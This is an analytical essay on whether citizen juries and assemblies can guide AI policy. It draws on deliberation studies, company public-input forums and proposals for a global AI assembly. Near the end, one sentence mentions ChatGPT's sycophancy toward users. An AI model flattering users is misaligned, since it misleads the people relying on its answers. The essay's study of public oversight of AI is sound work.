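Inviting equal numbers of witnesses from each side may not be enough to get both sides equal attention. In the Irish transcripts, topics raised by female experts received less attention afterwards than those raised by male experts, by more than half a standard deviation on the researchers' measure. Women gave only 23 of the 64 presentations, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But if most of the critics on an AI panel were women and most of the supporters were men, the critics' concerns might get less discussion even if both sides had equal time.

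### When jurors changed their minds

The jurors on the three Scottish juries on wind farms answered the same questions four times: on arrival, after hearing the witnesses, when they returned two or three weeks later, and after a day of discussion. This makes it possible to see more closely when opinions changed. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) combined the answers into three scales. The table gives the average scores for wind power and energy policy, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

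| Jury | Local wind farms | On arrival | After the witnesses | After the break | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None existing or planned | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh | One under consideration | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy | A large one nearby | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All jurors | | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

The jurors as a whole became 3.9 points more negative, and 3.1 points of that change came on the day they heard the witnesses. The other two scales, on local wind farms and on planning, have a similar pattern. Opinions hardly changed during the break, even though 88% of the jurors looked for more information in the handbook, on the internet or from friends and family.

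Helensburgh, with only 14 of the 47 jurors, accounts for about two thirds of the change on the first day. Without it, the average shift towards a more negative view would have been about 1.5 points. Three juries are too few to say much about juries in general. When the researchers allowed for jurors in the same town influencing one another, the first day's effect on this scale was no longer significant at the 5% level.

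The Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries heard the same five witnesses. Their average views were 3.9 points apart on arrival and 10.5 points apart at the end. After the testimony, jurors' opinions became more alike in Helensburgh and more varied in Aberfeldy. Jurors' existing views seem to have affected how they responded, because the two juries should have ended up closer together if the testimony alone had determined their conclusions.

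Balanced testimony can produce a lopsided result if the jury itself is unbalanced, and this can easily happen by chance with a jury of 14, like the one in Helensburgh. People with moderately favourable views of wind power had been especially likely to drop out before that jury met, and its one consistent supporter of wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Several jurors favoured nuclear power, perhaps because a nuclear submarine base employs many people in the area, so a witness who also favoured it may have found an unusually receptive audience.

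It is also unclear why all three juries became more negative. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the jurors found the issue more complicated than they had expected and became more sceptical. The opponents may instead have been better speakers. The researchers acknowledge that witnesses from seemingly authoritative organisations may have had too much influence on jurors who knew little about the subject. To choose between these explanations, they would have needed another jury with different advocates.

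In an earlier Australian jury, held in 2000, twelve randomly selected citizens spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road in the country's far north-east, according to the report *Deliberation in the Wilderness*. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) similarly found, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during their formal discussions.

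The information stage lasted three times as long as the discussion stage, but Goodin and Niemeyer argue that this doesn't fully explain its greater influence, because the changes weren't proportional to the time spent. In Scotland, the two stages were equally long. Coming first could also have given the information stage an advantage, but Canadian citizens' assemblies held discussions both before and after their information sessions, and the information still had the most influence.

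Goodin and Niemeyer explain the pattern by what they call "deliberation within". A juror who knows that she will have to defend her position tomorrow starts weighing the arguments as soon as she hears them. If they are right, jurors who change their minds during testimony aren't necessarily deferring to the speaker. But deference would produce the same change at the same time, so researchers can't distinguish the two by surveying jurors at each stage. Jurors also talk to one another during the information stage, when they prepare questions or have lunch.

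### Information alone in Tanzania

A deliberative poll in Tanzania included a group that received only information. In 2010 the country discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual GDP. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with the gas. They randomly chose 702 to watch a video of about 30 minutes on the options. They then invited 401 of these viewers, also chosen at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015. The 370 who came discussed the options in groups of about 15 and questioned panels of experts.

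The researchers reinterviewed 93% of the original sample by phone some weeks later. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each treatment changed people's views compared with those who received neither.

| Outcome | Video only | Video, experts and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
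| Support for spending it on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People who only watched the video learned something about the gas but didn't noticeably change their opinions. Those who also attended the event learned more and changed their minds on several questions. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, rather than information alone, caused the changes.

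The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The event combined discussion with sessions in which people questioned experts, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. It also lasted two days, and a half-hour video is a weak substitute for that much information. Someone who spent two days questioning experts without joining any discussion might have changed her mind just as much.

The other results give some reason to think the experts were important. The researchers randomly assigned people to discussion groups and facilitators. They found no sign that participants moved towards the initial views of their group, or of its men, its richer members or its more educated members, though these estimates are imprecise. The estimate for facilitators is more precise and also close to zero. The group someone joined made no significant difference to their final opinions either. If discussion had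 caused most of the changes, one might expect groups to have moved in different directions. Hearing the same experts would explain why the groups changed in similar ways, but so would the same good arguments coming up in every group.

This would also fit the Scottish and Australian results, which otherwise seem to contradict the Tanzanian ones. The "information" stage mattered most in the Scottish and Australian juries, while information alone changed almost nothing in Tanzania. But the jurors got much of their information by questioning witnesses in person, and the Tanzanian video viewers had nobody to question. Perhaps people change their minds when they can ask an expert about whatever is bothering them, since a video or written briefing can't resolve a doubt that its authors didn't anticipate.

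The participants don't seem to have simply adopted the views of specialists. Economists in Tanzania mostly favoured exporting the gas, and participants moved towards that view. But the International Monetary Fund's standard advice was to save most of the revenue, and participants still strongly favoured spending it. The researchers also surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, from government, universities, charities and development banks. Participants moved towards the elite's view on cash payments and away from it on exports. Checking for capture by the experts at the event would also require knowing their views. The researchers surveyed the facilitators beforehand to check whether participants moved towards their views, and organisers could do the same with witnesses.

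A US trial described in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* had a better comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 503 people aged 50 or over to three groups. One was invited to a day of expert presentations and discussion, another received the same experts' annotated slides by post, and the third received only the surveys. Because the first two groups were given the same presentations, a difference between them is less likely to come from the content. It could still come from discussing the issue, questioning the experts or paying more attention. A fourth group that questioned the experts but had no discussion would help separate these explanations.

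### Whether these results apply to AI

People probably depend more on expert witnesses when the subject is AI. The Finnish participants averaged 32 out of 40 on a test of their knowledge of COVID-19 before their event. At Meta's 2023 forum, most scores on questions about chatbots were below 50% even afterwards. The tests differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but few people have had a reason to learn how a language model works. According to research on deliberative polls that Thompson and colleagues cite, people who start with the least knowledge change their opinions the most.

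AI experts also disagree about more basic things than the Finnish experts, who mostly differed in emphasis and all thought Finland had done well compared with other countries. Two AI researchers with similar training can disagree about whether AI will replace most office workers within five years. A panel deciding what a chatbot should tell a student who wants to become an accountant would need some view on this.

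A simple model shows how these two differences combine. Suppose a panel member ends up with a weighted average of her own estimate and a witness's, where *w* is the weight she gives to the witness:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × witness's estimate

If two similar people hear different witnesses, their new estimates will differ by *w* times the gap between the witnesses' estimates. The figures below are invented.

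| Question | Own estimate | Witnesses' estimates | Weight on the witness | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of infected people who need hospital care | 10% | 3% or 5% | 0.3 | 7.9% or 8.5% |
| Chance that AI replaces most office workers within five years | 30% | 10% or 70% | 0.7 | 16% or 58% |

Which witness someone hears hardly matters on the medical question, but on the AI question it could determine whether the chatbot encourages the student or warns her. Changing the witnesses could therefore have almost no effect in a study of COVID-19 but a large effect in the same study on AI.

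If the two people heard both AI witnesses and gave each equal weight, they would reach the same estimate again, 37%. This makes balance more important for AI than for COVID-19, but harder to achieve, because someone has to decide which forecasts are credible enough to include. If organisers replaced the witness who said 70% with one who said 30%, the panel would still hear two sides, but the estimate would fall from 37% to 23%.

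The results from other subjects should apply better to questions that people can judge from experience. Jurors in Aberfeldy lived near a large wind farm, and their opinions changed less on the first day than those of the Helensburgh jurors, although the two towns also differed in other ways. Someone who has used an AI agent for a year probably has a settled view on whether it should ask before spending her money, and a witness would find that view harder to change. She has no such experience with much more capable systems, so her opinion about how they should behave will depend more on which witnesses she hears.

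Researchers could test this directly by randomly dividing the participants in a large forum on AI into two groups. Each group would question a different set of witnesses on the first day and then take a survey. The groups would swap witnesses on the second day, as in Finland, so that everyone heard both sets. To reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points in support for a rule, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or perhaps 520 if people in the same small discussion group influenced one another a little. Meta's 2023 forum was large enough in total, though its participants were spread across four countries.

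## Who decides what happens to the recommendations

Even when a panel hears balanced testimony and reaches a well-informed verdict, its recommendations affect an AI model only if whoever controls the model acts on them. The company that paid for the panel can ignore the recommendations, adopt only the ones it likes, or interpret them in a way the members never intended.

Selective adoption may be especially hard to notice. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations about companion chatbots. The company was already planning eight of them, seven others would cost it almost nothing, and five would lose it money. If it adopts all but the last five, it can truthfully announce that it followed three quarters of the panel's advice, even though the panel changed only seven minor things and none of those that mattered to the company.

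### From advice to binding decisions

The table shows four degrees of authority a panel could have, using the example of a recommendation that a companion chatbot should never try to stop a user from ending a conversation.

| Authority | What the company must do | How the recommendation could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Receive it | The company does nothing and gives no explanation |
| Duty to reply | Publish a decision and its reasons by a set date | The company refuses for a weak reason |
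| Default | Adopt it unless the company gives a good enough reason by a set date | Whoever judges the reasons is too lenient |
| Binding decision | Adopt it | Engineers interpret it narrowly, or the training doesn't work |

A duty to reply is easy for a company to meet, but it exposes selective adoption, because the company has to list the five refusals alongside the 15 adoptions. A default also puts the panel's rule into effect if the company misses the deadline, whereas under a duty to reply the old rule stays in place.

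A default also leaves room to correct a panel's mistakes. The company might object that a chatbot should try to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrives. The panel may not have thought of this and would probably accept an exception. But if the company judges its own reasons, a default is hardly stronger than a duty to reply. It would be better to have the reconvened panel or an independent board judge them.

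Giving a panel more authority also increases the incentive to capture it. A company has much more reason to fight over the panel's question and the choice of witnesses if the verdict will bind it than if it can ignore the verdict. The citizens' council that Frazier proposes would have intermediate authority, since AI companies could legally ignore its choices but would lose certain federal contracts if they did.

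### What the companies did with the results

When Meta published the results of its 2023 forum on chatbots, it promised to hold a similar forum in other countries and share those results too, and it did both. In the same announcement, Meta said its teams were reviewing the findings, which "can help plan for future work", but it did not name any feature or policy that would change. The automatic muting tool in Meta's virtual worlds is a clearer example of Meta acting on a forum's results, but it came from the earlier forum on harassment.

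OpenAI's 2025 survey led to changes in its Model Spec, though OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt. Two years earlier, its Democratic Inputs to AI programme had funded ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

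She has a similar complaint about Anthropic. In 2023 the company showed that it could train a model on the public's principles, but it then had a small team write the 2026 constitution, with advice from outside experts. Anthropic interviewed many more people in 2025, when an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. But the interviews gave those users no say over the constitution's text.

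Landemore campaigns for citizens' assemblies, so she isn't a neutral judge of the companies. Still, Anthropic's account of how it wrote the constitution supports her main point.

It is hard to prove that a panel caused a change even when a company does what the panel wanted. If Meta let users delete a chatbot's memory of them, it might be following its forum's advice, complying with privacy law, copying a competitor or acting on an ordinary survey. A company could make its panel's influence much easier to judge by publishing its plans on each question before the panel meets, then reporting a year later what it did.

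### How governments have used panels

In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience had met three times over three months to cover subjects including AI, social media, political transparency, inequality and crisis preparedness. People made further suggestions at more than 500 local events and on an online platform.

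According to The Brussels Times, the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience and build on its European Democracy Shield initiative, presented a year earlier. The recommendations are therefore advisory, and the Commission could keep this promise by reading all 23 without changing anything. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who received them, said they "reinforce our commitment" to trust and safer online spaces, which is easy to say of recommendations that ask for nothing new. A better test would be how the Commission responds to a recommendation that conflicts with its plans.

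A panel in Taiwan reportedly had a more tangible result. In 2024 the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, wanted to reduce scam advertisements that used AI-generated imitations of real people. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for ideas, then chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of about ten. As Tang describes it, participants had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further. A language model combined the proposals from 44 virtual rooms into one package, which 85% of participants endorsed and the rest said they could live with.

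Parties across the legislature then supported the measures, and Tang (2026), the organiser, says that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The figure has no comparison group. Some scammers may have switched to other methods, and the government might have passed similar rules without a panel. The government wanted to stop the scams as much as the participants did, so the case doesn't show how the government would treat advice it disliked.

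The participants' vote on the package is still worth copying. It took place after the language model had written the package, so participants, unlike those in OpenAI's survey, could have rejected a version that misrepresented them.

Tang says the ministry now holds assemblies for every category of AI risk and recruits people harmed by AI systems. These participants know the harm from experience, but they aren't representative of the population, so we can't infer from their verdict what Taiwanese people in general would accept.

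### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such agreement isn't enough, because companies fear their rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments.

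Their argument uses the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter settles for a hare only if he doubts the others will keep to the plan. The table shows an invented version with two countries and what the first country gains from each outcome.

| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
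|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The first country should therefore slow down if *p* is above two thirds. If its confidence that its rival would slow down rose from 50% to 80%, its best choice would change from racing to slowing down without anyone forcing it.

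Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification, but rival governments have little reason to trust them because the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply. An independent assembly could be the witness.

The argument depends on the numbers in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any possible *p*. The country would then race however much it trusted its rival, and a witness would make no difference. President Trump seems to see the situation this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including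 the leader. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, which experts disagree about.

The assembly would also depend on experts more than most panels do. Its members could decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they couldn't inspect a model or check whether a company had secretly started training a new one. If their only information came from evaluators the companies had chosen, the assembly would be no more credible than those evaluators. It would need to choose some evaluators itself, preferably including people whom the US and Chinese governments both trust.

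### The campaign for a citizens' track at the United Nations

A more modest plan is to attach public deliberation to existing international talks. Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, is campaigning to make community assemblies and global deliberation a central part of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026, then published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

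Connected by Data, now the campaign's interim secretariat, set out several ways this could work in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). Regional panels could meet before a summit and send delegates or rapporteurs to present their conclusions. A randomly selected global assembly could write a consensus report, with self-organised community assemblies alongside it. Or partners in many countries could hold local discussions following a common plan and combine the findings.

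The talks lack public voices. When the UN Security Council discussed AI's existential risks in 2026, the only speakers besides countries' representatives were technology executives and one scientist, Yoshua Bengio, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. But a citizens' track would advise bodies that have little power over AI companies. It would matter more if governments created the international agency that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed to oversee the most advanced AI.

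### Mandate, speed and enforcement

Critics can ask who gave a global assembly the right to speak for humanity. If 1,000 members were drawn at random from the world's population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States, and Norway would have no members about half the time. The US government could easily dismiss such a body, and some members might not feel free to criticise their own governments.

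Landemore's August essay answers a similar objection by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a reason to start with an imperfect process, but only if people can revise the result. They may not be able to if an early decision about AI has permanent effects.

Speed is another problem, because a global assembly could take years to organise. Landemore therefore suggests three stages:

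1. AI models ask people around the world what they want from AI, and produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies consider the main issues, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

If time runs out, there would at least be a draft. But the first stage would rely on the platforms of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, whereas the September proposal requires independence from the labs. The first stage would also miss many people who avoid chatbots, perhaps because they dislike AI. Landemore concedes that AI models can distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Participants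 in later stages could correct the draft, but it would still influence what they discussed, much as the seed statements did in Collective Constitutional AI.

Moving quickly is also risky. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* compares an early assembly on AI with a hypothetical climate assembly in the early 1970s. If that assembly had concluded that climate change was a problem for the distant future, governments might have cited its verdict for decades. Any global verdict should therefore have an expiry date.

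*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can keep up with technology because they can reconvene quickly. That is plausible for members who have already learned the basics, but not for a new panel. Even an experienced panel could not have responded to ChatGPT's sycophancy as fast as OpenAI did once users complained. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a better use of panels, in which they set limits in advance, officials act within those limits during an emergency, and an assembly later reviews whether the officials acted legitimately.

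Enforcement is the hardest problem. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it. She accepts that many governments violate the Declaration daily, but thinks a weak norm is better than none. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to computer chips on favourable terms. Such penalties might work on a small country that needs chips, but much less well on the United States, whose companies lead the field.

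Better inspection alone wouldn't solve this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). An assembly that learned a company had broken a promise would likewise need a government, a large customer or a court to act on its findings.

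### Whether the public would accept a panel's verdict

Public pressure could give a panel some power if people outside it accepted its verdict. An opinion piece republished by JBizNews as *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong* cites Blue Rose Research polling in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set rules for AI. But people who like the idea of a panel could still reject its conclusions, and "helping" could mean anything from giving advice to casting a binding vote.

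Public support also doesn't guarantee action. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown. A panel could add details these polls lack, such as which kinds of research to delay and what people would give up in return. Frazier (2026) likewise notes that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals (*Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduction to an interview with Tang).

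The Oregon experiments, in which voters read a panel's statement, are more direct evidence that a panel can influence people who weren't on it. But those voters received the facts and the panel's endorsement together. To find out whether the endorsement itself corrects false beliefs, researchers have to give two groups the same expert information and tell only one that a panel of citizens endorsed it. The endorsement might matter a good deal for AI, because someone who distrusts an engineer from an AI company may believe the same explanation from people like herself.

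People who wanted a different result are the hardest to convince to accept a decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested one way to win their acceptance with 181 online workers. They randomly varied whether participants were interviewed by an AI about their lives and opinions, and whether they could explore a chart of other people's views that included recordings of people describing the experiences behind them. Participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences on subjects such as the minimum wage. Those who had explored the chart considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, though they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

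The participants were crowd-workers judging decisions that would never affect them, so the effect might be smaller for a real rule. If the effect does carry over, a panel on companion chatbots should publish its members' experiences and reasons as well as its vote. But the same method could make people more accepting of a bad decision. A company could play moving testimony from a panel's members while announcing a rule that the panel had rejected, so the public would also need to see the panel's original recommendations.
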